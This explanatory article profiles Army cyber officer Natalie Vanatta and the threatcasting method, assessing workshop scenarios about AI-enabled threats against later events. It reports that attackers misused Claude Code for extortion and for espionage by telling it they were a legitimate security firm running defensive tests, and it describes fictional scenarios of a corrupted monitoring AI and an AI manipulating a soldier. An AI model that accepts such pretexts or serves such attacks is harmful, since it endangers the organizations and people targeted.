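# Natalie Vanatta on anticipating and countering AI-enabled cyber and information threats

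## Who is Natalie Vanatta, and where did she make her case?

Natalie Vanatta is a US Army cyber officer and applied mathematician. From about 2016 she argued that armies, companies and governments should imagine attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI) a decade before they arrive and start countering them immediately. She made this case mainly from the Army Cyber Institute, a think tank at the US Military Academy at West Point. Her method was threatcasting, in which small groups write stories about threats ten years ahead and then work backwards to steps people could take today. The futurist Brian David Johnson created threatcasting at the chipmaker Intel and co-wrote most of her publications about it.

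That partnership often makes it hard to tell which ideas are Vanatta's. Only one short magazine column presents the case in her words alone. The rest is joint work or a record of what workshop participants imagined.

### An officer and a mathematician

Vanatta earned her doctorate at the Naval Postgraduate School in 2013. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Natalie Elizabeth Vanatta*, her dissertation was on solving polynomial equations with several unknowns in a finite field, a number system with a finite number of elements. Such equations arise in the analysis of ciphers. She also has degrees in computer engineering and systems engineering.

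The fullest account of her career accompanies the textbook she wrote with Johnson and Cyndi Coon. In more than 20 years of service, she led a platoon in Germany, commanded a company in Kuwait and ran operations for a battalion in Italy. She was later technical director of Joint Task Force Ares, the unit that US Cyber Command created to fight the Islamic State online. In the Cyber National Mission Force, another part of Cyber Command, she led a team that defended the country's critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's podcast interview page, *Natalie Vanatta, Academy Professor, Army Cyber Institute*, describes her as a "national cyber protection team leader", presumably because of this post. She was a distinguished visiting professor at the National Security Agency in 2017 and 2021.

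In mid-2017 Vanatta was a major, an assistant professor and the Institute's deputy chief of research. By the time of the textbook, she was a lieutenant colonel and led the Institute's research team on emerging technologies. She also taught at West Point and, as an adjunct, at Columbia University. Her post at the end of 2026 is unclear.

### The Institute and the Lab

The Army Cyber Institute says it exists because the United States has historically struggled to foresee how civilian technology would change combat. Its staff do academic research, advise Army leaders and look for solutions "where the Army is not already looking". They also build relationships with businesses, especially in nearby New York City, because companies own much of what an attacker might strike. One of the institute's larger projects, Jack Voltaic, examined how the whole Army could help defend critical infrastructure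 from cyber attack. Congress wrote that project into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, according to the U.S. Army's *Cyber warrant officer leads West Point research program*.

The Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University is the Institute's partner in this work. It opened on 14 February 2017 to run workshops, publish their results and teach the method. Johnson was its director and Vanatta its senior advisor. The lab's subjects go well beyond AI and the Army. ASU News' *Looking for trouble in all the right places* (2021) describes a scenario from one of its reports in which federal troops restrict travel between states during a pandemic. The Army's funding for the partnership was modest, at $268,034 from June 2019 to October 2021, or about $115,000 a year, according to Arizona State University's *Cyber Threatcasting*.

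The Lab opens its big meetings with a poem, and Johnson favours T. S. Eliot. Johnson, Vanatta and Coon (2021) report in *Threatcasting* that the senior advisor chooses a lyric by the pop band Chumbawamba about getting up again after being knocked down. She says participants grow gloomy over the futures they invent and start to pity the characters who have to live in them, so they need reminding that the purpose is to find a way out.

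### The argument and its terms

Vanatta and Johnson (2018) open *Threatcasting*, a technical note for a military modelling journal, with an example from 1941. Admiral Ernest King, then commander of the Atlantic Fleet, used a mathematical model to work out which ships the United States should build first for a war on two oceans. The "I" who recalls teaching this example at West Point is evidently Vanatta. Her point is that cyber conflict is harder to model this way. The note does not explain why, but planners cannot count the weaknesses in software that does not exist yet the way King's planners could count ships and shipyards.

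So she turned from equations to structured imagination. Digital threats change faster than military planning does, and the Army's planning also has a gap, which Vanatta and Johnson place about ten years out. Operational forces don't look that far ahead, while the long-range thinkers at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command start further out. To be ready for an attack that far off, defenders must picture what an adversary might exploit and begin to act years before there is an attack to study. This is a good reason for somebody to watch the ten-year horizon, but whether people in a workshop can anticipate threats that far ahead depends on the method.

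Fernando Maymi of Soar Technology, rather than Vanatta, gave a very quotable version of the idea. In *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017), the report of a workshop on weaponized AI, he wants defenders to be better at "imagining the futures they may hope to exploit". Maymi had been at the Army Cyber Institute the year before.

The argument relies mainly on four terms. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, rather than the prediction of one. Vanatta and Johnson stress that it is not a crystal ball. On this view, a story set in 2027 that doesn't come true is not a failed forecast, because its authors offered it as one possibility among many.

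In the 2017 report, "weaponized AI" means artificial intelligence that serves as a weapon, "intentionally or otherwise". The term therefore includes harm from people who carelessly build or release a system without intending an attack, and one of the report's three main threats concerns such carelessness.

Information warfare is the use of information to mislead, manipulate or weaken an opponent's people, leaders or forces. A familiar example is a false story that spreads online, which can also cause harm offline. In May 2019, about 50 people from universities, industry and the military met at Arizona State University to work on what the organizers called weaponized narratives. According to ASU News' *Fighting the threats of the future now* (2019), the worry was that someone immersed in such material would carry out an armed attack on a place of worship.

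Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power, ports, transport, finance and health care. Private companies own many of them. Armies depend on them too. Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* cites US joint doctrine that energy, transportation, communications and the defence industry are essential to mobilizing forces and sending them abroad. An adversary could therefore keep troops at home by attacking these systems instead of a military base. The Army cannot guard them all by itself, so Vanatta's audience always included people outside it. *A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2019) reports on the Institute's first workshop, held in August 2016. It adds that many automated supply chains were not considered critical, so they lacked the backup and protection that the energy grid and water systems had.

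### The column of July 2017

Vanatta's clearest short statement of her case is a one-page article in *Computer*, the magazine of the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for engineers. In *Envisioning the Future to Empower Action*, Vanatta (2017) begins by imagining a tweet that ends the world as we know it in 2027, which she grants sounds highly implausible. She then turns to a workshop held in Arizona in early May, where 47 people produced 22 imagined futures. Their subjects included AI, the growing complexity of software, the division of work between people and machines, and the shrinking room for covert intelligence gathering.

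Vanatta writes that imagining life ten years out was "freeing" because participants no longer had to assume that technology, society or the world order would stay as they were. They could then take a bad future and ask which decisions by society had let the attackers in, which path of development in industry had created the weakness, whether regulators had set standards with no thought for security, and what government had done or left undone. She argues that if people can reconstruct how a bad outcome came about, they can look for choices that could lead to a better one.

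Vanatta also hoped that the stories, by showing the consequences of ten years of inaction, would attract investment in underlying problems now. She concedes that to engineers, the workshop's solutions "might appear to be common sense", and she sees the fiction's value in teaching people without a technical background. That claim is more modest than those usually made for foresight, and easier to defend. But if specialists already know the remedies, threatcasting is useful only where a story persuades somebody to fund them, and the column cites no case in which one did.

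She and the other participants chose to focus on what individuals, companies and communities could do, though government would also have to take measures. The page ends with a request for its readers, as engineers and computer scientists, to suggest subjects to explore next.

### Where the case appeared, and who wrote it

The case was first presented publicly in a talk at ShmooCon, a hacker convention in Washington. The text, *A Widening Attack Plain* by Johnson and Vanatta, appears in the convention's proceedings for both 2017 and 2018. The talk probably dates from 2017, since Johnson and Vanatta discuss only the August 2016 workshop and do not mention the larger one that followed in May 2017. Much of the wording is identical to the summary in the workshop report, which is credited mainly to Johnson, so the talk is weak evidence of what Vanatta in particular thought.

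Johnson and Vanatta explained the idea to general readers in 2017 in *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*, an article for the online magazine Slate. It opens with a blackmailer forcing a bank programmer to tamper with trading software, and it acknowledges that participants cannot prepare for a threat none of them can imagine. It also describes how the technology company Cisco used a story about a terrorist attack through an automated supply chain, based on one of the Lab's reports, to introduce a two-day meeting of large companies. The companies funded four of the meeting's five proposals on the spot, though the article does not separate the effect of the story from that of the meeting.

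| Date | Work | Main audience | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | West Point workshop, with a report by Johnson | Army, government, industry, universities | Johnson "with other participants", Vanatta among them |
| Probably 2017 | ShmooCon talk by Johnson and Vanatta | Hackers and security researchers | Shared, Johnson as primary author |
| July 2017 | *Computer* column by Vanatta | Engineers and computer scientists | Vanatta alone |
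| 2017 | Slate article by Johnson and Vanatta | General readers | Shared |
| September 2017 | *The New Dogs of War* by Johnson and colleagues | Military, government, industry, the public | Johnson, Vanatta, Alida Draudt and Julia Rose West |
| October 2018 | Journal note by Vanatta and Johnson | Military modellers | Shared, Vanatta as first author |
| 2021, reprinted 2022 | Textbook by Johnson and colleagues | Students and practitioners | Johnson, Vanatta and Coon |

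Vanatta influenced the 2017 report as a speaker as well as a co-author. She gave one of the six talks that participants used as raw material. Hers was a survey of the growth of cyber and of people's relationship with machines. Vanatta and Johnson reported the next year that participants drew 90 talking points from the six talks. Twenty came from hers, more than from any other speaker's, including those of the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris and the anthropologist Genevieve Bell. Small groups created the stories, and the Lab later analyzed them to identify the report's three threats, so it would be wrong to quote any of these as Vanatta's personal forecast.

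Several of the outlets had ties to the project. Johnson edited the *Computer* column. Arizona State University, the Lab's home, was a partner in Future Tense, the Slate series that ran the article. Johnson and Vanatta edit the book series that begins with their textbook. Among the longer pieces, only the 2018 journal note has no visible tie of this sort. The seven items are therefore closer to a small group explaining its work to different audiences than to seven separate endorsements, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

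A few other appearances are harder to date. Vanatta was listed as a speaker at a Rocky Mountain security conference while she was deputy chief of research. *Natalie Vanatta*, an expert profile on the national security news site The Cipher Brief, gives her the same title. It includes the opening of an article in which she calls the common defence the federal government's "foundational truth and purpose", whereas in the column she mostly left government's role aside. In the 22-minute podcast interview for GovCIO Media, she explained threatcasting and discussed how AI could help people manage cyber risk.

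Vanatta's known public writing and remarks on the subject date mostly from 2016 to 2022. Nearly everything she wrote or said about AI-enabled attacks predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and the far more capable systems that attackers and defenders use today.

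## How does threatcasting work, and how far can it be trusted?

How people came up with the stories from 2017 largely determines whether they are still worth reading. Threatcasting is good at producing detailed stories and lists of things to do. There is much less reason to trust it to show which threats are likely, and its creators mostly don't claim that it can.

### The case against two-force scenarios

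Threatcasting dates from 2007, when Johnson adapted the process he used to imagine what people would want from future technology. In their Slate article, Johnson and Vanatta describe it as a descendant of scenario planning, in which an organization picks the forces that matter most to it and asks what happens as each one changes. A carmaker might choose petrol prices and unemployment. Each can rise or fall, so the company plans for four futures.

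Johnson and Vanatta object that these futures lack detail and don't lead to clear actions. A manager learns that fuel is expensive and jobs are scarce, but not who gets hurt or what the company should do about it. They also think the approach treats an organization as having little control over its future, and that two forces are too few. In their example, a nuclear power industry plans around politics and technology, but regulation turns out to matter most.

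This criticism of the two-force version is fair, but planners could add regulation as a third force and consider eight futures. The older approach also has the advantage of covering every combination of the forces the planners chose, which threatcasting does not. Johnson and Vanatta call traditional tools necessary but not sufficient, and threatcasting borrows from those tools.

### From six talks to a story

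In their 2018 note, Vanatta and Johnson describe the four phases of threatcasting and illustrate them with one group from Threatcasting West, a workshop held in May 2017. The organizers divided the participants into groups of three or four, small enough for everyone to speak. Organizers mix ages, backgrounds and levels of education. Most participants should have practical knowledge of how to stop a threat or recover from it, but organizers also include some young people, professional futurists and outliers.

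In the first phase, research synthesis, participants watch experts talk, usually for 10 to 15 minutes each, about where their fields are heading over the next decade. The groups then pick out the important points and write down what each could lead to, whether that is good or bad, and what "we" should do about it. "We" can mean anyone from the group to all of humanity. The six talks in 2017 produced six numbered lists.

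In the second phase, futurecasting, each group rolls a 20-sided die to draw one point from each list. Johnson and colleagues explain that without the dice, people often pick "easy" points that fit the future they already expect. Under the worksheet's instructions, groups have five minutes for this and should not be afraid of points that conflict.

Vanatta and Johnson follow group 1214, which they say drew these six ideas:

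- AI is another manifestation of what it means to be human.
- There is an unregulated race to create the first super-AI.
- People with security clearances are at growing risk from adversaries.
- Organizations must re-examine their economic and risk models.
- The next generation of AI will be adaptive, self-learning and intuitive, and its systems will reach a "singularity" together.
- A society of modern separatists will reject AI and digital life.

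The group's original worksheet differs slightly. The separatists were a "wild card", an extra idea on top of the six. The question drawn from the sixth list, which came from Vanatta's own talk, was whether secret operations would still be possible in a world full of sensors. Another roll made the adversary a state instead of a criminal organization.

The group had to set all this in 2027, ten years ahead. Most governments, chief executives and current projects don't last that long, so participants don't have to defend any of them, but today's research still applies. The choice of ten years may also come partly from Johnson's time at Intel. According to the textbook Vanatta and Johnson wrote with Coon, the company needed about that long to design, develop and deploy a microprocessor.

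Next, the group invents a person with a family, a job and a home in a particular place, and works out how the threat affects that person. The result is a short story based on the research, called a science fiction prototype. Group 1214 invented Gill Bates, a technology billionaire whose AI makes electricity distribution in cities more efficient. In 2024 he moves his American researchers to a small, wealthy country in the Middle East, where a childhood friend is president of a university.

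By 2027 Gill discovers that his hosts are using the AI to direct a robot army. It has attacked a neighbouring country at the points where damage to the power grid causes the most disruption. His own team had been using that grid to train the system, and his friend had been passing the technology to the government. Gill asks the United States for help. The army then invades a second country and hits targets the original AI had never worked on.

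The group then takes the adversary's side and asks what the adversary needs and what stands in its way. Gill's hosts lacked expertise in AI and robotics, so they invited him. They also needed a manufacturer that knew about the plan, because tanks built without seats might raise suspicion. Such details give threatcasting an advantage over a grid of four futures, because an intelligence analyst could look for tanks without seats. Moderators, who are usually trained futurists, question each group about whether its story is plausible.

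### Working backwards

The third phase is backcasting, or reasoning backwards from an imagined future to the steps that would cause or prevent it. Planners traditionally start from a future they want, whereas threatcasting groups usually start from one they want to avoid. They look for gates, which are actions within defenders' control that could disrupt the threat, lessen it or help recovery. They also look for flags, which are hard-to-reverse events outside defenders' control that signal the future is approaching.

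Group 1214 proposed three gates:

- Governments, universities and companies should work out which AI research has both civilian and military uses, and make researchers aware of the risks.
- Countries should secure their infrastructure and have backups for critical systems.
- AI research should be an open, collective effort that no single country or company controls.

Vanatta and Johnson describe the last gate as aspirational. It could also have backfired in Gill's world, because the host country's main obstacle was a lack of expertise, and open research would have made expertise easier to acquire. The gate also conflicts with the group's own timetable, which includes a step for 2018 to 2022 in which the United States restricts its researchers from doing weaponizable AI work overseas.

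For the following four years, the group wanted a kill switch for technology that could become a weapon. It also wanted a military force that used no networked equipment, which it named "Equipped With Only Kinetic System" troops. The initials spell Ewoks, the creatures who help defeat a high-tech army in *Star Wars*.

The three flags are less convincing:

- Market forces give companies an economic incentive to develop AI.
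- Technology spreads until private companies can match states in space and cyber operations.
- The host country has plenty of money but limited resources and regional influence.

These flags are mostly conditions rather than events. Companies already had an economic incentive to develop AI in 2017, and the group gave no threshold for judging when any of the flags had appeared. The tanks without seats would have been a better flag. Another group, whose story involved an attack on a digital currency exchange, listed governments using cryptocurrency as a reserve or banking system, which people could check.

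### From 22 futures to one report

Groups normally go through futurecasting and backcasting three or four times, rolling the dice again each time. Threatcasting West produced 22 futures in two days. In the final phase, synthesis, four researchers spent 30 days studying the futures separately so that a dominant personality wouldn't sway the others. They then met for a day, grouped their ideas and chose the three "most interesting" threats and a few broader themes. They spent another 60 days on research and writing.

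Working separately first was a sensible precaution. But an interesting threat isn't necessarily a likely one, and the researchers also added details from their own expertise. The published version of Gill's story describes a much more sweeping threat than the one the group wrote down. In it, Johnson and colleagues have him building a super-AI to manage the world's energy and end climate change, and the story closes with his team ending the world.

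By 2021 the method had six phases, because the textbook counts preparation and the delivery of findings as separate phases. Vanatta and Johnson note that senior leaders may not have time for a long report of the findings, and that a four-page graphic novella is easier to digest and share.

### What the stories can sample

The six lists at Threatcasting West contained 19, 15, 10, 15, 11 and 20 points. Vanatta and Johnson do not calculate the number of possible combinations, but multiplying these figures gives about 9.4 million, before counting wild cards or the choice of adversary. The 22 futures therefore covered at most about one combination in 430,000.

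That makes the coverage look worse than it was, because some points overlap. The list from Vanatta's talk, for example, mentions the end of Moore's law (the long-running trend towards denser computer chips) in at least three places. If the dice were fair, 22 draws would include about 69 of the 90 points on average. So a workshop of this size can explore most of the experts' points, but very few of the possible combinations.

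The number of stories about a threat is also weak evidence of how likely it is. More than ten prototypes from the workshop were variations on AI surveillance and coercion, but all the participants had heard the same six talks, and the dice only decided which parts of those talks each group used. The count mostly reflects what the speakers and participants were thinking about. Threatcasting assigns no probabilities that could correct for this.

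The organizers also influence the results by choosing the themes. They ask senior leaders and outside thinkers what worries them most or what nobody is working on yet. This should catch some neglected dangers, but it will miss those that none of these people worry about.

Workshop participants came away from Paul Thomas's talk on the economic perspective with the objection that focusing on the negative was limiting their sample. They suggested also holding "opportunity casting" events. Looking for benefits could reveal more threats too, since people who see only the upside of a technology may unintentionally speed up a danger.

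### Could it have foreseen Hiroshima?

Threatcasting misses threats that nobody can imagine. In Slate, Johnson and Vanatta doubt that an exercise in 1935 would have led anyone to anticipate the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki ten years later. They also deliberately leave out some possibilities, such as the discovery of sentient life elsewhere in the galaxy, because these seem so unlikely.

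Vanatta and Johnson make a bolder claim in their 2018 note. They still doubt that people with only the data of 1935 could have imagined everything that led to the bombs, but they now think threatcasting "could have gotten us closer to a Hiroshima prediction than most". They give no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

Johnson and colleagues mention H. G. Wells in the 2017 report, but neither passage does. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about the destructive use of atomic weapons, in 1914, so a well-read participant could have brought the idea to the workshop in 1935. This gives the bolder claim some support, especially since threatcasting uses science fiction as an input.

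It also suggests that the main problem was judging whether an imagined threat would become real, rather than imagining it. Wells's readers had no good way to tell whether atomic weapons would remain fiction, and a workshop that assigns no probabilities would not have helped them much. The report instead cites the novel because it did not stop atomic research, and Johnson and colleagues don't want their own stories to delay AI.

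Vanatta and Johnson's main reply to such doubts is that threatcasting is meant to prepare people, not to predict events. Their note quotes Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, who told West Point cadets in 2011, "We have never once gotten it right", referring to predictions of the country's next military engagement. Their textbook with Coon adds President Eisenhower's remark that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything". People who have thought through one emergency may well cope better with a different one. But preparation costs money, and an official choosing between two threats still needs some idea of which is more likely.

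Johnson offers an anecdote in the textbook as evidence that the preparation works. Rhett Hernandez, a retired general and the first head of US Army Cyber Command, took part in a session at West Point. Months later he told Johnson that news about a new technology had not surprised him, because "We have a plan". Johnson names neither the technology nor the plan, so nobody else can judge how closely the two matched. People also remember a scenario that came true more easily than the many that didn't.

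Their other reply, that gates and flags let people go back and check a future, is more promising. People can see whether a flag appeared when the group expected it and whether the recommended action worked, if somebody took it. The 2018 note proposes such checks but doesn't carry any out, and they would be difficult with flags as vague as group 1214's.

### Has it improved any decisions?

The most concrete result Johnson and Vanatta cite is that four out of five concepts were funded at the Cisco summit, which opened with the supply-chain story "Two Days After Tuesday". But that was close to normal for Cisco's innovation labs, where three out of four concepts had historically received a funding commitment, according to Cisco's *Introducing two new startups built from scratch by enterprise innovation*. At that rate, a lab with five concepts would get at least four of them funded about 63% of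 the time, even without a threatcasting story.

One concept from the summit became Hopper, a blockchain-secured online marketplace where businesses could buy technology products. Hopper has only a loose connection to a terrorist attack, and fits better with the blockchain site UNLOCK's description of the lab as an event about using blockchain to secure supply chains. The story may have made the discussion livelier, but there is little sign that it changed what the companies funded.

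Other organizations have used threatcasting. Early users included the US Air Force Academy, which applied it to cyber warfare and autonomous weapons, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which applied it to wildfires and earthquakes. Hares (2022), in *What could protect us from future cyber threats?*, describes an annual exercise at the payments company Mastercard, whose security chief praised the practice in testimony to Congress. Johnson told her that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre also used it.

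The Army also kept using threatcasting. Beum (2021), in *Building relationships to combat future cyber threats*, describes a virtual exercise in which 23 participants from 13 organizations were asked to imagine that China had become the dominant world power. A participant from Army Futures Command wanted to see whether his team could adopt parts of the method.

The repeat users evidently find the exercise worthwhile, which is some evidence in its favour, but they could enjoy the discussions and value the contacts without making better decisions afterwards. A proper test would check whether groups that used threatcasting were better prepared than similar groups that planned in another way. None of these accounts includes such a test.

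Nolan Hedglin, a West Point cadet who had taken part in Threatcasting West, tried to make the stories easier to test. In his 2018 mathematics honours thesis, he proposed turning them into agent-based simulations, in which many simulated actors follow simple rules and affect one another. He began with "Two Days After Tuesday", representing its users, attackers, defenders and technology as separate agents. A researcher could then add a gate, run the simulation many times and see how often the attack still succeeded.

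When Vanatta and Johnson described the project, Hedglin had started a proof of concept, but they had no results to report. Even a finished simulation would depend on assumptions the story doesn't provide, such as how quickly defenders notice an attack. It could show which gate works best under those assumptions, but not how likely the attack is.

### Software that watches for flags

Vanatta and Johnson also suggested in 2018 that software could search the internet for signs of the flags and warn people when a future was approaching. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) supported this idea in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, where they judged that tracking signs of conflict was one of the two most promising uses of AI in warning governments about geopolitical events. The other was working out possible scenarios right after a shock, which is close to what threatcasting groups do by hand.

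In an April 2025 assessment, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Major events are rare, the data about them are patchy, and much depends on individual leaders who may act on impulse. They cited some reported successes, including a company's predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks. They also recommended an expensive long-term project to simulate the causes of conflict thousands of times, which resembles Hedglin's idea on a much larger scale. AI systems have become much better at forecasting since then.

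A flag is useful only if it is much more likely to appear when the threat is approaching than when it isn't. Vanatta and Johnson expected that finding real examples of the flags would help validate the imagined future. But a program looking for economic incentives to develop AI would find them every day, whether or not anyone was building a robot army, and better software would not fix such a badly written flag. A flag also needs a date and a clear test, so that an AI system can estimate how likely the flag is to appear by then and people can later check the estimate. A group could add these during backcasting, while the details of its story are fresh.

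## Which AI-enabled threats did she and her co-authors describe, and what has happened since?

Vanatta and her co-authors were often right about how people would use AI against other people. They said much less about AI agents that attack without anyone telling them to, and at least two such attacks happened in July 2026. The 2016 and 2017 workshops produced 36 futures in total, so some were bound to resemble later events, and a match doesn't prove that the method works.

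### A bomb behind the milk

In August 2016, Vanatta and 24 other participants in a workshop at West Point wrote 14 scenarios set about ten years ahead. In his report on the workshop, Johnson described a widening "attack plain", his variation on "attack surface", the security term for all the points where an attacker could get in. Until then, most cyber attacks had stolen or leaked data. He expected attackers to go on to manipulate individuals through social media, shut down physical systems and make automated machines cause harm. The worst attacks would be "blended", with a digital attack opening the way for a physical one.

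Johnson thought automation would help attackers because machines often act on data they can't check. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that a bombing had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 share index fell by about 1%, briefly wiping out $136 billion. Automated systems are also designed for efficiency, so anyone who knows what a system's owners want it to maximize can predict how it will react.

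One of the futures, "A Case of Misbehaving Appliances", is set in New York in 2025. Terrorists backed by the fictional Republic of Kraznovia want to get a radioactive bomb past the scanners at the port of Red Hook, Brooklyn. They pose as reporters and pay a port worker to tell them when scanners break down. Two of the three scanners fail, and the spare parts are in Pennsylvania. The terrorists know this because they have been watching the supply chain through the poorly secured computers of a small business in New Jersey.

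They then hire a network of millions of hacked refrigerators, which order huge amounts of dairy products at premium rates. The AI that manages deliveries prioritises the groceries because they are more profitable, so the spare parts stay where they are. The port resorts to checking a few containers by hand, which gives the bomb a 90% chance of getting through. It explodes too early and misses the centre of the city, but still kills many people near the port.

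The terrorists can only watch the delivery AI. They never tamper with it, and it works exactly as its owners intended. This is the story's best idea, because a company could secure that AI perfectly and still help deliver the bomb.

*Two Days After Tuesday* (Johnson, 2019) retells the plot as a comic, which Cisco first released for its 2017 meeting of large companies. Symbols in the comic correspond to five areas of business opportunity, including cross-border transactions and 3D printing. The locations are different in Johnson and Vanatta's summary for Slate, where the bomb goes off in downtown New York and Red Hook is in New Jersey.

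No such attack took place in 2025, when driverless trucks were still rare. The hacked appliances were more realistic. In October 2016, two months after the workshop, Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and other household devices, knocked major American websites offline. Johnson was also right that attackers would need less and less skill. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a criminal who seemed unable to write working malware without AI had used Claude to make ransomware and was selling it.

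### From a profile to a traitor

The first of the three threats in the 2017 report is AI surveillance and coercion. Johnson and colleagues describe an attacker who combines social media posts, medical records, security footage, location data and public records into a detailed profile of each person. The AI then searches the profiles for a weakness, which the attacker uses to force someone to act. An employee of the target already has access to it, so the attacker may not need to break in.

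AI makes it much easier to look for people to blackmail. A criminal could choose a bank, then use AI to search all its employees and their families for someone to threaten.

Harriet Downs is such a victim, a programmer at Goldman Sachs who works on the AI that trades shares. On the train to London, a man with a lion tattoo on his neck shows her a video of a mistake she made while drunk. He wants her to insert code that will make the AI sell millions of shares at once, so that his friends can make billions by betting on the fall. If she refuses, she will lose her family and her job. In the 2017 report, other AIs are also monitoring Harriet, have identified her as at risk and may be able to help. This makes the ending uncomfortable, because her best hope is more surveillance. Johnson and Vanatta left these other AIs out of the Slate version.

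David Gioe, a historian at the Army Cyber Institute and former CIA officer who spoke at the workshop, doubted that coercion would be so easy. He said that anyone with a security clearance was vulnerable to the theft of personal data. His own clearance form was among those that hackers stole from the US government's personnel office in 2015. But he added that even for a hostile intelligence service with a lot of information about someone, using it to recruit or pressure that person "isn't as easy as it sounds".

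An attacker can also use someone without that person realizing it. *Engineering a Traitor* (Johnson, 2019), a graphic novella that was in its second edition by 2018, tells the story of Captain Jake Roberts, an Army engineer. Over a year, an AI secretly nudges him away from his colleagues until he no longer trusts his commanding officer. According to Inverse's *These Army Graphic Novels Predict the Future of Cyber Warfare*, the AI also fills his news with despairing stories, and attackers hijack his relatives' social media accounts to distance him from his family. He gives security information to a "friend" he met online, and the attackers then alter his social media to make him look like a radicalized terrorist. A small device that ends up in a building's maintenance system leads to an undetected missile attack on Houston, which kills thousands. Roberts takes the blame and is convicted as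 a traitor.

In her foreword, Vanatta warns that adversaries may recruit and radicalize soldiers in new ways, and that their influence operations "might take place years before the first shot is fired". Her point holds even without the missile, because an adversary who made a few officers distrust their commanders would already have achieved something.

The closest real case is an extortion campaign that Anthropic described in August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services. The AI helped choose which data to take, analyzed the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote threats tailored to each victim. This closely matches the progression from data to weakness to threat, but the criminal wanted money and threatened organizations instead of forcing an employee to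 sabotage one. The case also involved nothing like the year-long isolation of Captain Roberts.

### A robbery in the appendix

The closest match with 2026 is a story that Johnson and colleagues put in an appendix. One group at the 2017 workshop invented a character named Peter Gox, who runs a digital currency exchange that promises complete anonymity. The French government and some of France's former West African colonies want to identify terrorists among his customers, so they hire a criminal "cyber militia".

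The criminals get in by becoming customers of the exchange, and they spend months monitoring transactions. They also gradually corrupt the exchange's monitoring AI so that it raises no alarm when they empty the reserves. France gets the names, while the criminals keep the money. Several small European countries that used the exchange as their main bank are left with nothing.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

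The group had included that element nine years earlier, along with the link to a state and the long preparation. France's motive is different, and no country lost its reserves in the real theft, but the match is still close. It also shows the problem with choosing threats because they are interesting, since the eight stories that Johnson and colleagues wrote up for the main report included one about a garbage truck but not this one.

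### Why an AI weapons factory is hard to find

The second threat Johnson and colleagues describe is an "AI weapons factory", which they argue would leave fewer signs than a nuclear weapons program. A nuclear program needs plutonium or enriched uranium, specialized equipment and physicists, and other countries can look for these. An AI weapons factory needs computers, data and programmers, but so does a video game studio or a financial trading company. The authors ask how anyone would notice scientists moving from "game design to country overthrow". An intelligence agency could easily suspect harmless entrepreneurs while missing a weapons developer who pretends to be one. The work can also be spread across many places.

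In the story of Gill, the billionaire whose energy AI ends up directing a robot army, even the factory workers don't know what they are making, so an investigator who relied on informants would fail.

The argument is partly out of date. Developers train the most capable AI models in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and need specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But someone can misuse a finished model with little more than an account or a copy of it.

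In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators had told it that it was helping a legitimate security company with defensive tests. This closely matches the fear that someone would turn an AI with lawful purposes into a weapon, and the deception resembles how Gill's hosts tricked him. The case involved no robot army, and no hidden factory because the spies didn't need one.

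### Careless destabilization

The third threat is the disruption that Johnson and colleagues expected AI to cause in work, medicine and public life. They thought it careless to track the dangers without changing how companies develop and use AI. The disruption has no single attacker, but an adversary could take advantage of it.

They were most concerned that an adversary could destroy the public's trust in digital technology and that it might not come back. People tend to trust digital technology from the start, whereas most didn't feel safe flying until after the Second World War. In one story, a doctor in rural Taiwan notices that the medical AI she has relied on for two years has recommended the wrong drug for a simple complaint. She now has to wonder how often it was wrong before and whether someone caused the mistake.

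Job losses could create willing saboteurs. In one scenario, 55-year-old James rides in a self-driving garbage truck in Houston, ready to press a stop button. He expects to lose his job within six months. Then he reads that London had to rehire its drivers after unexplained safety incidents that many people suspect the drivers' union caused. He starts to think about how he could make Houston's system fail. Vanatta and her co-authors also worried that alarming talk about unemployment could destabilize society more than the unemployment itself.

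This threat is so broad that almost any bad news about AI would fit it, and political advertising fits it only loosely. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, political groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that month's US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Some of the ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Fortune reported that more than 70% of the 220 AI-made videos that researchers had found by 11 October didn't disclose the use of AI.

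Fakes like these could well damage trust, although the spending figures don't show whether they did. Those behind these ads were mostly American political groups trying to win elections, whereas Johnson and colleagues had imagined an adversary persuading Americans that they were doomed and that their government wouldn't help.

The authors argued that the United States must develop "true" AI before a rival with a different moral outlook does. They warned that even a week's lead would give a rival a significant advantage. This argument is in tension with their warning about carelessness, because a developer who fears losing by a week has good reason to skip safety tests that would take a month.

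### The weapons that scholars overlooked

Johnson and colleagues complained that scholars were debating superintelligence and killer robots while neglecting "mid-level" AI weapons. They meant simpler systems that criminals or states could use to watch and manipulate people inside companies. They had reviewed academic publications and found little on the subject.

The extortion and espionage of 2025 suggest that Vanatta and her co-authors were right to worry about simpler weapons. However, they don't explain how they did their review, and other researchers were already studying AI-enabled threats. In February 2017, three months before Threatcasting West, a workshop in Oxford discussed how people might misuse AI. It led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which appeared a year later and covered automated hacking and targeted propaganda.

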